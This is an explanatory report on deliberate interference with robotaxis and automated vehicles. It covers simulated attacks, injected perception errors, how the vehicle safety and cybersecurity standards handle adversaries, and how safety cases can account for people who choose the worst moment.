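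The attacks were least successful when the cars tried to keep at least 11 m apart, especially at the lowest speed, 20 m/s (72 km/h). When the gaps were very short, the car behind often hit the attacker. But even 11 m is a short gap at 20 m/s, because a car covers it in 0.55 seconds. The cruise control in the earlier simulation of false lidar objects kept a gap of 1.8 seconds, or 36 m at the same speed. The results therefore point to a risk for automated cars that follow very closely, but have little bearing on a robotaxi that keeps a normal distance. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues did not test a complete driving system and left attackers who weave through traffic to future work.

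### Injecting perception errors

Some adversaries attack the sensors instead of obstructing the vehicle. Engineers can test the effect without lasers or paint by altering the information that the perception software sends to the planning and control software. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), using a simulator in which an AV had to cross a one-way street by finding a gap between five cars that had the right of way.

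The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. For each run with errors, they chose the type of error, its settings, its probability and whether it was intermittent or lasted the whole run. They recorded whether the autonomous vehicle hit another car and how close it came. The injected errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09, from roughly one run in 100 to three or four. They also reduced the average minimum distance to another car from 8.62 to 7.02 m.

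| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with no injected error | Reduction in minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| A real car is missing | 5.20 times | 1.42 m |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.92 times | 1.85 m |
| Cars appear in the wrong direction | 2.52 times | 1.72 m |
| A car appears that does not exist | 2.23 times | 1.60 m |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 times | 1.11 m |
| Cars appear at the wrong distance | 1.46 times (not significant) | 1.52 m |

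The last row shows why counting collisions is not enough. Wrong distances had no clear effect on the number of crashes but brought the AV closer to other cars, which could matter in heavier traffic.

The effects also varied widely within the averages. Shifting the apparent position of cars by 25° in one direction multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while the same shift in the other direction had no significant effect. A delay of about 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but one of about 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Hiding or faking the third car in the line reduced the odds to 0.24 times the normal level. The average over such settings is informative for random faults, but an adversary would look for the most harmful setting, so a test for deliberate interference should also report the worst result.

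The method does not depend on how a sensor error arose, so it can cover many kinds of sensor attack but cannot show whether an attacker could produce a particular error on a real vehicle. Nascimento and colleagues tested a deliberately simple control program at only one junction, so AVs in commercial fleets might react quite differently.

### Simulators, live tests and adversaries who learn

All these results come from simulators, which can be wrong about the vehicle, the road or the people. Suppose a simulator assumes braking of 7 m/s², but the real road is slippery and allows only 4 m/s². In the stepping-out test at 25 m, the simulated car stops with 4.3 m to spare, but the real car hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. Engineers can find errors like this by repeating some of the tests on a closed track, with a soft dummy in place of the pedestrian.

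Checking whether simulated people behave like real adversaries is harder. A dummy moves as its operators planned, and researchers cannot let volunteers risk being hit. Precautions can also change how people behave. In Soni and Fox's trial, for example, the safety operator made some volunteers bolder. Nascimento and colleagues consider it too risky to inject faults into vehicles in real traffic. Live tests are therefore good for measuring braking and detection, but less useful for learning what a hostile person would do around a vehicle moving at normal speed.

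Real adversaries also learn between attempts. If each new trick has a 2% chance of exposing a weakness, independently of the others, 50 tricks have a 64% chance of exposing at least one. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues point out that an attack that works on one automated vehicle could work predictably on many others. An attacker can also be more confident that an automated vehicle will avoid hitting them than that a human driver will.

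A fixed list of tests cannot represent an attacker who learns by experimenting, because developers can adjust the software until it passes every test. A search like the one in *D4+* comes closer, since it uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. The number of attempts it needs roughly indicates how much experimenting an attacker would have to do. However, the search has the advantage of an exact score after every run, while a person sees only how the vehicle moved. Developers have to repeat the search after each software update, because a change that defeats one trick may make another possible.

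## Which safety standards cover deliberate interference?

The standards and regulations a company follows partly determine how thoroughly it must look for weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. Most of these documents address one kind of cause, such as a broken part or a software intrusion. The cybersecurity documents cover deliberate attacks, but only on electronics and software. None of the main documents focuses mainly on people physically interfering with a vehicle, so the requirements for dealing with them are scattered. Standards are voluntary unless a law or customer requires them, while regulations are binding in the countries that apply them.

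### Faults and design limits

ISO's *Road vehicles -- Functional safety -- Part 1* (2018) is part of the ISO 26262 series, which covers "possible hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A brake controller that stops responding is a typical example. ISO 26262 doesn't apply when someone steps in front of a car that is working normally, because nothing has malfunctioned. It matters only indirectly, because it helps to ensure that the brakes work when needed.

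A car can also be dangerous without a fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These include gaps in the specification, such as a missing rule for horse riders, and limits in performance, such as a camera that can't see when facing low sun. The low sun is a triggering condition, meaning a circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour.

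ISO 21448 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. Remote assistance is in scope if it can lead to a safety hazard. The overload of Waymo's assistants during the San Francisco power cut would arguably qualify, since a waiting car delayed an ambulance. ISO 21448 would not cover the same overload if an intruder had caused it by breaking into the company's servers, because the cause would be a cybersecurity threat.

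### Is a prank misuse, feature abuse or neither?

A driver who reads messages while a lane-keeping system steers is misusing it in a way its designers could foresee. A driver who tricks the system into working with nobody at the wheel goes further, and a manufacturer could reasonably call that feature abuse. Unlike these drivers, a pedestrian who steps out to tease a robotaxi is not using the vehicle in the ordinary sense. The scope of ISO 21448 does not state how to classify outsiders, so any answer is an interpretation, and at least three are possible.

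The prank could count as misuse because the pedestrian exploits the vehicle's pedestrian braking for a purpose nobody intended. Manufacturers can easily foresee this after years of similar incidents.

Stepping in front of a car for fun to make it brake could also count as feature abuse, because the act is deliberate and the brakes are not intended for that purpose. But the exclusion for feature abuse applies only to actions that "clearly" violate the intended use. Designers expect people to cross in front of the car and expect it to brake for them, so only the pedestrian's motive is unusual.

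The most convincing interpretation is that the prank is neither, and that the pedestrian is part of the traffic the car has to handle, like a jaywalker or a running child. The step into the road is then a triggering condition. If it exposes a weakness, such as failing to slow down for people at the kerb, that weakness is in scope whatever the pedestrian's motive. This interpretation also fits what sensors can measure, since a car can't tell a prank from a stumble in the first second.

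The choice of interpretation makes little difference to testing for a single deliberate step into the road, because the manufacturer has to allow for people who stumble into the road anyway. It matters more for acts that rarely happen by accident, such as stepping out ten times in a row or putting a cone on the bonnet. A manufacturer that classes these as feature abuse can leave them out of its ISO 21448 analysis. Under all three interpretations, ISO 21448 deals with the risk of harm, so it doesn't cover a prank that only makes passengers late.

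### Attacks on electronics

Cybersecurity standards address deliberate attacks. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a system's concept to its decommissioning. Engineers identify what has value, what damage an attack could do and which steps an attacker would take. They also rate attack feasibility, which ISO/SAE defines as the "ease of successfully carrying out" those steps. An easy attack with severe consequences then gets priority over a difficult one with mild consequences.

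The same rating would be useful for physical interference. Putting a cone on a bonnet takes no skill and almost no money, so its feasibility rating would be very high. But ISO/SAE 21434 applies only to electrical and electronic systems and does not require engineers to rate this kind of interference.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval. UNECE is the UN body that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules. A manufacturer needs approval for each vehicle type and a certificate for its cybersecurity management, which is valid for up to three years. It must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection. The approval authority then checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures itself. The manufacturer must also report its monitoring results, including any new attacks, at least once a year.

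An annex to the regulation lists threats that every risk assessment must consider. The list covers most of the attacks on software and fleets described earlier, including staff abusing their server access, attacks that disable servers, tampered updates and floods of junk messages. UNECE requires vehicles to counter forged radio messages by verifying that each message is authentic and unaltered. Verification does not stop a flood, so UNECE separately requires measures to detect floods and recover from them.

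Attacks on sensors are harder to classify. The annex includes "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information that a sensor collects. Shining a laser at a lidar seems to fit. Paint on a camera lens also changes what the sensor collects, but involves no electronic signal. UNECE defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" and does not define a cyber threat. A manufacturer could include paint, because it must consider any relevant risk beyond those in the annex. It could also argue that paint is not a cyber threat.

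The annex lists nothing specific about cones, boxes or altered road signs. UNECE's *UN R155* (2022) summarizes a workshop with the countries involved. Participants concluded that the regulation works mainly through the risk assessment it requires, and they warned against turning the annex into a checklist. That warning applies especially to robotaxis, because a company that worked only from the list would miss some of the easiest ways to stop its vehicles.

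### What a car may assume about other people

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model must include, because a planner programmed to allow for the worst possible behaviour from everyone would hardly move the vehicle. IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Deliberate obstruction of robotaxis meets that test in cities where people have done it repeatedly.

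The assumptions are limits on movement. For a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car, they are

v(t) ≤ v_max, h′(t) ≤ h′_max and ρ ≤ ρ_max

Here v is the pedestrian's speed, h′ is how quickly they change direction and ρ is how long they take to respond. The scenarios include people who cross against a red signal and drivers who ignore the right of way. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, offers guidance on choosing and checking the values.

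The choice of values matters a great deal. Studies that IEEE reviewed put average walking speeds at crosswalks between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s, but one measured a jaywalker at 4.6 m/s, and the highest running speed was 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the best sprinters. Suppose someone 2 m from the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h starts moving towards it, and the car begins to respond immediately, with the same delay and braking as before. A person walking at 1.5 m/s enters the path after 1.3 seconds, when the car has slowed to about 29 km/h. At 4.6 m/s, the person gets there in 0.43 seconds, before the brakes take effect.

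A similar limit applies to hostile drivers who brake hard in front of an AV. IEEE cites a German regulation that lets an AV assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². If both cars travel at 50 km/h, an AV that allows for braking at 10 m/s² needs a gap of about 11 m. An AV that assumed a maximum of 5 m/s² would keep a gap of only about 2 m and would hit a car that braked harder than 5 m/s².

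A car that is safe against every movement within limits of this kind is also safe against an adversary who stays within them, even one who chooses the worst moment. But setting the limits depends on judging which movements occur at a credible rate. They may exclude a movement that almost never happens by accident, even though an adversary could make it deliberately. The limits also do not describe someone who keeps coming back or refuses to leave.

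The IEEE standard excludes errors in perception and prediction, so it does not cover paint or false sensor signals. IEEE also states that following the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Malicious acts in a safety case

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, deals most directly with deliberate physical interference. It sets out what a company must address in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL (2023) includes human contributions to risk from passengers, pedestrians, other road users, cargo handlers and maintenance staff, including "accidental and malicious physical acts". It also covers foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor.

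UL 4600 contains lists of topics, called prompt elements, that the company has to consider. The company can exclude a difficult situation from its operational design domain (ODD), but must argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a company that does not operate in snow still has to plan for unexpected snowfall during a trip. It might argue that the car can stop in its lane, and show with evidence that this would happen rarely enough to be acceptable.

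The same reasoning applies to hostile crowds. A company may decide not to serve a street during a protest, but a crowd can form around a car that is already there. UL's scope also includes a crowd that has spilled into the road at a fire, with emergency crews, victims and onlookers moving in all directions. Such a crowd may block the car as completely as a hostile one.

UL 4600 still leaves the company a lot of freedom. It sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. It doesn't require a vehicle to provide full service in every situation, so a company could satisfy the standard with a robotaxi that any prankster can stop, as long as the company can argue that the stops are safe. The standard also doesn't cover how well human staff drive or supervise a vehicle remotely. On information security, it requires a security plan and consideration of some issues particular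 to AVs, but leaves the details to other standards.

### Four acts compared

The table applies the documents to four acts. Asterisks mark interpretations, where the wording does not settle the question.

| Document | Pedestrian steps out to tease the car | Cone on the bonnet | Paint on a camera lens | Forged radio message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
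| ISO 21448 | Covered as a triggering condition* | Unclear; may be feature abuse* | Unclear; may be feature abuse* | Excluded |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear* | Covered |
| UN Regulation 155 | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear* | Covered |
| IEEE 2846 | Covered if the movement is within the limits* | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| UL 4600 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered mainly through a security plan |

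Forged messages have the clearest coverage. Regulation 155 requires protection against them, ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to manage the risk, and ISO 21448 leaves the subject to those two documents. Three documents cover deliberate interference by pedestrians, and the overlap is useful because each addresses a different part of the problem. IEEE 2846 covers the person's movements, ISO 21448 covers the car's weaknesses, and UL 4600 covers the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

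Only UL 4600 clearly covers using a cone to stop an autonomous car. The other documents probably don't cover it because the car stops as designed and the cone hurts nobody. The stopped car can still cause harm if it blocks a fire engine, but a manufacturer that has dismissed the act as feature abuse may never examine the consequences.

Paint is the most likely of the four to be overlooked, because two teams may each leave it to the other. Engineers working on ISO 21448 already have to consider mud and rain on a lens, but may regard deliberate paint as an attack for the security team to handle. The security team may see no electronic intrusion and pass it back. A company can avoid this by listing physical attacks on sensors separately and making one team responsible for them. The tests are largely the same as for mud, but they also need to cover someone painting several cameras at once or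 waiting until the car is in an awkward place.

### Driverless trucks and other machines

ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, applies to AGVs. Its draft scope covered foreseeable misuse but not the added hazards of public areas. The general machine safety standard, ISO 12100, gives carelessness, shortcuts and the behaviour of children as examples of foreseeable misuse. A worker who cuts through an AGV's protective field to save time fits these examples. The examples could be read to include or exclude a worker who keeps stepping into the field to stop deliveries.

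The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, is more explicit about adversaries. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires protection against accidental or intentional corruption of safety-critical software and data. These rules would apply to flaws like those in the Unitree and Pudu robots if an intruder could exploit them to make a robot dangerous. They would not cover someone who merely keeps a robot from making its delivery, because a delay is not a hazardous situation.

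The Machinery Regulation excludes road vehicles that need type approval under the EU's vehicle rules, so it does not cover robotaxis. It probably applies to small delivery robots, which ISO 3691-4 was not written for. UL designed UL 4600 for uses beyond cars, including mining and farming, so a delivery company could use it to address theft and vandalism that create a safety risk.

### The position in December 2026

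The standards are changing, but the gap for feature abuse remains. ISO is revising ISO 21448, and a working draft reached the study stage on 3 July 2026. The new version's listed scope excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse in the same words as the current one, though the committee could change this before publication. ISO has also marked ISO 26262 for revision, and ISO/SAE 21434 is under review. The latest published edition of UL 4600 is the third, from March 2023.

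ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems and includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. It is a technical specification, which carries less weight than a full international standard. Handling safety and security in one process could help developers guard against deliberate acts such as putting paint on a lens, provided they consider those acts.

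The new UN rules take two forms. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model that countries can write into their own law, and Regulation 185 lets countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. Under the UN notice of 30 July, Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on fixed tests. An annex to Regulation 185 lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals.

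Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft sets no numerical performance limits. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, from a vehicle security company, describes the goal as matching a competent human driver in avoiding foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries. A pedestrian who steps out on purpose is foreseeable, but a collision may not be preventable if the car is only 5 m away. The manufacturer would have to argue which of these collisions count as preventable.

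Regulation 185 also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. The United Kingdom proposed guidance on this rule in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, a vehicle may slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn, even if others have to adjust their speed. Those examples don't settle whether a robotaxi that waits ten minutes for a prankster is disrupting traffic unreasonably or only the prankster is. It would be sensible to excuse the wait but still expect the company to have a plan for ending it.

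Negotiators are working on additions. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a UK paper from October that suggests possible requirements for how a vehicle performs when it doesn't get the remote support it expects. Such requirements would be relevant when remote assistants are overloaded or their servers are attacked. Another UK paper discusses why a vehicle might enter its minimal risk condition. The summary lists collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the ODD and a failed handover to a human, but not a person blocking or damaging the vehicle. The agenda GlobalAutoRegs lists for a session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December includes interactions with other road users and hazards that arise without a fault.

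Japan's proposal to require a marker lamp on automated vehicles could make interference easier. Japan cites surveys in four countries in which about 70% of respondents supported an external sign that a vehicle is driving itself. The lamp would help police and other road users, but it would also help people who want to push in front of AVs identify them. Robotaxis are already easy to recognise, so the lamp would matter most for privately owned cars that look like ordinary ones.

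Rules differ in how far they address hostile people. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. The European Union requires manufacturers to document that a fully automated vehicle poses no unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users in relevant scenarios, and its rules for self-parking cars require a response to misuse and damage. California has one of the few rules that explicitly address the problem. It requires robotaxi companies to plan for "hostile individuals", but it focuses on protecting passengers.

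The US federal road safety agency, NHTSA, plans to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters, including safety cases, remote assistance, emergency crews and roadworks. None is specifically about deliberate interference, though several could cover it.

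## How can a safety case deal with someone who chooses the worst moment?

Under UL 4600, a company's safety case should cover malicious physical acts, but the company has to find a convincing argument itself. Engineers usually argue that ordinary hazards are rare. That argument doesn't work for attacks, because the adversary decides how often they happen and when.

### Why a low rate proves little

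To estimate the risk from a triggering condition, engineers multiply how often they expect it by the chance of harm each time:

expected injuries = n × p

Here n is the number of times the condition arises over some distance, and p is the chance that each occurrence injures someone. Suppose dirt or litter covers a robotaxi's front camera and makes the car stop in its lane 5 times in 50 million miles on average, and 1% of these stops injure someone. The fleet can then expect 0.05 injuries over that distance, or one per billion miles. If the stops are independent, the chance that bad luck produces more than ten of them over that distance is only 1.4%.

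Now one person covers cameras 30 times, about as often as one man is thought to have attacked robotaxis in Denver. The total rises from 5 to 35. The estimate of 5 may still be right for dirt and litter, but it no longer limits the total, because the person could have covered 60 cameras, or 300.

The person can also choose the place and time. Most accidental stops happen somewhere fairly harmless. Guidance from the University of York points out that an attacker who feeds false data to a vehicle's planner could trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction. If 20% of the deliberate stops injure someone, the expected number of injuries is

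5 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.20 = 6.05

That is 121 times the original estimate. The extra stops alone would have multiplied it by 7, and the choice of moment accounts for the remaining factor of about 17. Another 50 million miles of testing without the attacker would make the estimate for dirt and litter more precise, but would not show when someone will start covering cameras.

### Attackers who do their own research

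Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, raised a similar objection about terrorism, where the stakes are far higher but the same logic applies. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker therefore chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A different attacker, unsure what works, might copy whatever the experts put first, so even a random ranking would turn out to be right. A patient attacker waits for a day when success is almost certain, so the success rate depends partly on the attacker's patience.

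Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can investigate for themselves. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both partly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker chooses whichever attack is more likely to succeed. The table shows the expected deaths calculated from these figures.

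| Defence | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker learns whether B will work | Attacker learns whether each will work | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both partly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting only B is best if the attacker learns nothing more. But an attacker who discovers that an attack on B will fail will switch to A, which is unprotected. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the least bad worst case, here partly protecting both targets. A robotaxi company could likewise prepare for cones, covered sensors and people holding the bumper, instead of perfecting its response to the most common one so far.

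Research can also deter attackers. In the last scenario, there is a 28% chance that neither attack would work, in which case the attacker tries neither. A company might therefore benefit from showing publicly that its cars can cope with a well-known trick, provided they really can.

### What to argue instead

A company can try to show that the harm stays small however often the condition occurs. In the earlier stepping-out test, a car that had slowed to 30 km/h could stop for anyone who appeared at least 10 m ahead. That holds whether people step out 5 times or 5,000. Delay is harder to limit because it adds up. If each blocked car holds up a street for ten minutes, 30 blockages cause five hours of delay. The company could cap the delay at 30 minutes a day by suspending its service on a street after three blockages. But anyone could then use three cones to close that street to robotaxis.

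Engineers can also rate attacks by how hard they are to carry out. ISO/SAE 21434, the car cybersecurity standard, includes three example methods for this, which Breier and Hou (2026) examined in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. The most detailed method adds up scores for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. A total of 13 or less means the attack is highly feasible, and 25 or more means its feasibility is very low. Putting a cone on a bonnet would score about 0. None of the five factors measures motive, so engineers have to consider separately how many people would want to carry out the attack.

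These ratings depend heavily on judgement. Breier and Hou found that one type of attack on a car's electronics could receive any of the four ratings under this method, depending on who the attacker was and how much others had published about the technique. The other two methods give every attack that requires physical access the lowest rating, however well the manufacturer has protected the part. Under those methods, stopping a robotaxi with a cone would count as one of the least feasible attacks.

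Two of Breier and Hou's remedies would also suit physical interference. Engineers should not credit a defence with resisting an attack until they have the required evidence. They should also check whether an easier attack achieves the same result, because proving that a car resists lasers does little for its availability if a cone can also stop it.

Another approach is to describe a particular attacker and show that the vehicle can cope with them. Nuclear regulators have long worked this way. *Nuclear security assessment methodologies for regulated facilities* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2019) describes methods for showing that a site's protection works against a "design basis threat", the threat that the state expects the site to withstand. This approach does not require an estimate of how often attacks happen, but it covers only the attackers described. *Empirical Risk Analysis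 Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* argues that such models had left a gap in the physical security of water systems because they did not show how a site would withstand an unexpected attack.

Robotaxi companies could make the same mistake. *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026) describes a prank carried out through the booking system. A threat model limited to people who approach the car would not have covered it. Breier and Hou warn that engineers easily overlook a vehicle's owner, who has unlimited access and may want to disable a speed limiter or a safety monitor.

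Finally, a company can watch for signs that its safety argument no longer holds. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) attaches measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case. Some, such as crashes, measure harm directly, while others, such as sensor failures, give earlier warning. If an indicator shows that a claim is false, the company investigates and corrects the system or the argument, and may ground the fleet in the meantime.

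Suppose the fleet in the camera example drives 4 million miles a week, the company expects dirt and litter to cover 0.4 cameras a week, and it investigates whenever three or more are covered in a week. Dirt and litter alone would trigger an investigation about once every two and a half years. Someone who covered 30 cameras over 12 weeks would have a 55% chance of triggering one in the first week and an 80% chance within two weeks. That is quick enough for an attack that usually causes delay, but too slow if the first attempt could kill someone. Grounding the fleet in response would also give an adversary a new way to stop every car. Wagner and Carlan say that their framework does not yet cover security, and that companies still have to work out how to balance safety against availability when an indicator fails.

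### A short safety case for a car that people block

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, studied defeaters, objections that can undermine a claim in a safety case. They phrase each one as an "unless". For example, an operator can control a drone from the ground unless someone jams the signal. They searched 20 years of publications, found usable examples in only ten papers, and sorted the examples into seven categories, one of which covers deliberate attacks. They point out that an attack can defeat a claim that does not mention security.

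The example below uses invented numbers. Its threat model covers up to five adults on foot who have cones and other ordinary objects but no access to the car's software. They are willing to break the law, and they stay for up to 30 minutes. The main claim is that such people cannot create an unreasonable risk to anyone by blocking robotaxis.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | The claim holds unless |
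|---|---|---|
| The car does not hit anyone who steps out at least 10 m ahead | Searches for collisions in a simulator, with some repeated on a track | A parked van hid the person, so the car had not slowed down |
| The car stays still while anyone is touching it | Staged tests with people around a stationary car | Someone has covered the sensors that would detect them |
| The car leaves within ten seconds of having a clear route | Times from the same tests and from real trips | The planner mistakes a harmless object for an obstacle |
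| A passenger can reach a member of staff within 30 seconds | Call records, including the busiest hours | The mobile network fails |
| Staff can free five blocked cars in one district within ten minutes | Unannounced drills with the fire service | Traffic keeps the roadside teams from reaching the cars |
| The company usually notices a rise in blocking within two weeks | Weekly counts, checked by adding artificial incidents | The count leaves out short blockages |
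| The threat model covers the people who block cars in practice | Incident records and reviews by police officers and former protesters | Someone uses a method that nobody listed |

None of these claims depends on how often people block cars. The company can also use the threat model to work out how many staff it needs, because five people can each block one car. It should still estimate how many incidents could happen at once, since several groups might act on the same evening.

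Events have already shown that some of these objections are serious. On 4 July 2026, traffic in San Francisco kept tow trucks from reaching stuck Waymo cars. A company that had claimed it could free its cars within ten minutes would have to station teams closer to large events, keep its cars away from them, or claim a longer time and show that the delay was acceptable. If 50 people arrived instead of five, the argument would no longer apply, but the company would still need a plan for them.

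### Adding security to an existing safety case

Many companies already have a safety case that assumes nobody is trying to cause harm. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) sets out what has to change to account for attackers. It describes safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. Adding security to the safety case leaves the hazards the same, but changes the probability engineers should assign to each one causing an accident.

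They demonstrated this on the outline of a safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The original case had claims about the device's design, configuration, supply chain and future. The revised case explicitly described the attackers and their resources. It also added claims that the device would detect and respond to malicious events, would keep secret any information that could help an attacker, and could not be used to attack other systems. The claim about the device's future had covered only non-malicious changes, such as worn-out parts, and now had to cover deliberate attacks too. Some defences may weaken as attackers improve, which could shorten the device's working life.

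Bloomfield and colleagues proposed eight steps for finding out what to add to a safety case. Engineers describe the system and its surroundings, identify possible attackers, and refine their model of the system to the right level of detail. After a preliminary risk analysis, they work out specific attacks, concentrating on those with severe consequences, and match them to the attackers. They then review the defences, test how sensitive the conclusions are to doubtful assumptions, and report the results.

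The method suits robotaxis well because a company can keep its existing list of hazards. The list already includes "The car stops in a dangerous place", and the engineers only have to add a person who deliberately makes that happen as a possible cause. Bloomfield and colleagues also distinguish resilience to the threats a system was designed for from resilience to threats its designers dismissed or never imagined, and they call the second a "more formidable challenge". Their example was only an outline, so it shows what to consider but not whether the revised case would prevent attacks.

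The idea has since entered official guidance. *Security-informed safety*, from the British government security agency NPSA, calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores the effect of security. There was still little guidance on how to structure a joint argument, so *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), offers a framework for one. The club is still developing its principles for evaluating the risk.

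Companies also have trouble managing the evidence. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023), a doctoral thesis, presents CASCADE, a method for arguing that a product is acceptably secure. Engineers start from the assets that need protection and check the quality of the argument as they build it. Security experts at a large carmaker judged that the method would fit the company's way of working. In a separate study of companies in safety-critical industries, Mohamad found that individual teams mostly produced their own security evidence without a common system, and that the difficulties were more organisational than technical. This makes it more likely that neither the safety team nor the security team will deal with a threat such as paint on a camera lens.

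### Looking for accidents and attacks together

Engineers can avoid that gap by analysing hazards and threats at the same time. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they list the commands that control a system and ask how each could cause harm if it is given, withheld, mistimed or stopped too soon. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) credits William Young and Nancy Leveson with extending the method to security as STPA-Sec. *UniSTPA* (2025) describes later versions that researchers applied to battery management in hybrid cars and to connected automated vehicles.

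The table sketches such an analysis for one command, the instruction to a stopped robotaxi to move off.

| How the command goes wrong | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given while someone is touching the car | A camera misses a child beside the bumper | Someone has covered the camera | The car drags a person |
| Withheld when the car could go | Wind blows a cone into the lane | Someone puts a cone there | The car blocks an ambulance |
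| Given too late | Remote staff are busy after a power cut | Many people block cars at once | An attacker has time to break a window |
| Stopped too soon | The car brakes for drifting litter | Someone throws a box in front of it | The car stops again within the attacker's reach |

The harm in each row is the same whether the cause is accidental or deliberate, so one requirement can often cover both. Engineers can identify the problem without knowing how likely an attack is, but they need some sense of its likelihood to decide what to fix first. The analysis will also miss any cause that nobody thinks of.

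### Safety as a set of limits

A safety case can also depend less on rates if it defines "safe" differently. The car safety standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Waymo and Cruise have mainly presented their cars as safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that to be acceptably safe, a vehicle must meet a set of constraints as well as have a good average. These constraints could include legal duties, ethical limits and limits on who bears the risk.

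Suppose, to put numbers on one of their examples, that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 20 of them pedestrians. Driverless cars halve the total to 50 but double pedestrian deaths to 40. The average risk falls, yet pedestrians would have good reason to reject the cars.

Koopman and Widen base their argument on real incidents, including a 2023 case where a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Another robotaxi entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine answering an emergency call. One crashed into the back of an articulated bus after its software tracked only the front half. Others drove through emergency tape and into wet concrete.

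Koopman and Widen also include cases in which the main problem was disruption. San Francisco's emergency services recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work. The count later rose to 74, including 11 near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. Robotaxis were also stranded together when a concert reportedly overloaded the phone network. None of the cases of interference definitely harmed anyone, so a measure based on injuries would miss them. Similar problems have continued in Austin, where robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25% of incidents logged between July 2023 and June 2026, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. This figure doesn't measure how often such problems occur per trip.

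Koopman and Widen's definition of a loss includes harm to society, such as a delayed fire engine, and applies regardless of who is to blame. A company would therefore have to count a blocked ambulance as a loss even if a prankster had stopped the car by putting a cone on it. Koopman and Widen also suggest constraints that a car can follow without estimating risk, such as avoiding a road where another robotaxi is already stuck.

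Such a constraint works well against an adversary because it applies every time. But companies can't guarantee some constraints, such as that their cars will never block a fire engine, because a crowd can surround the cars. Somebody also has to decide which constraints count and which take priority when they conflict. Koopman and Widen want companies to identify everyone who might be affected, but they leave the best way of achieving each safety goal to other work.

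### When protection creates a new danger

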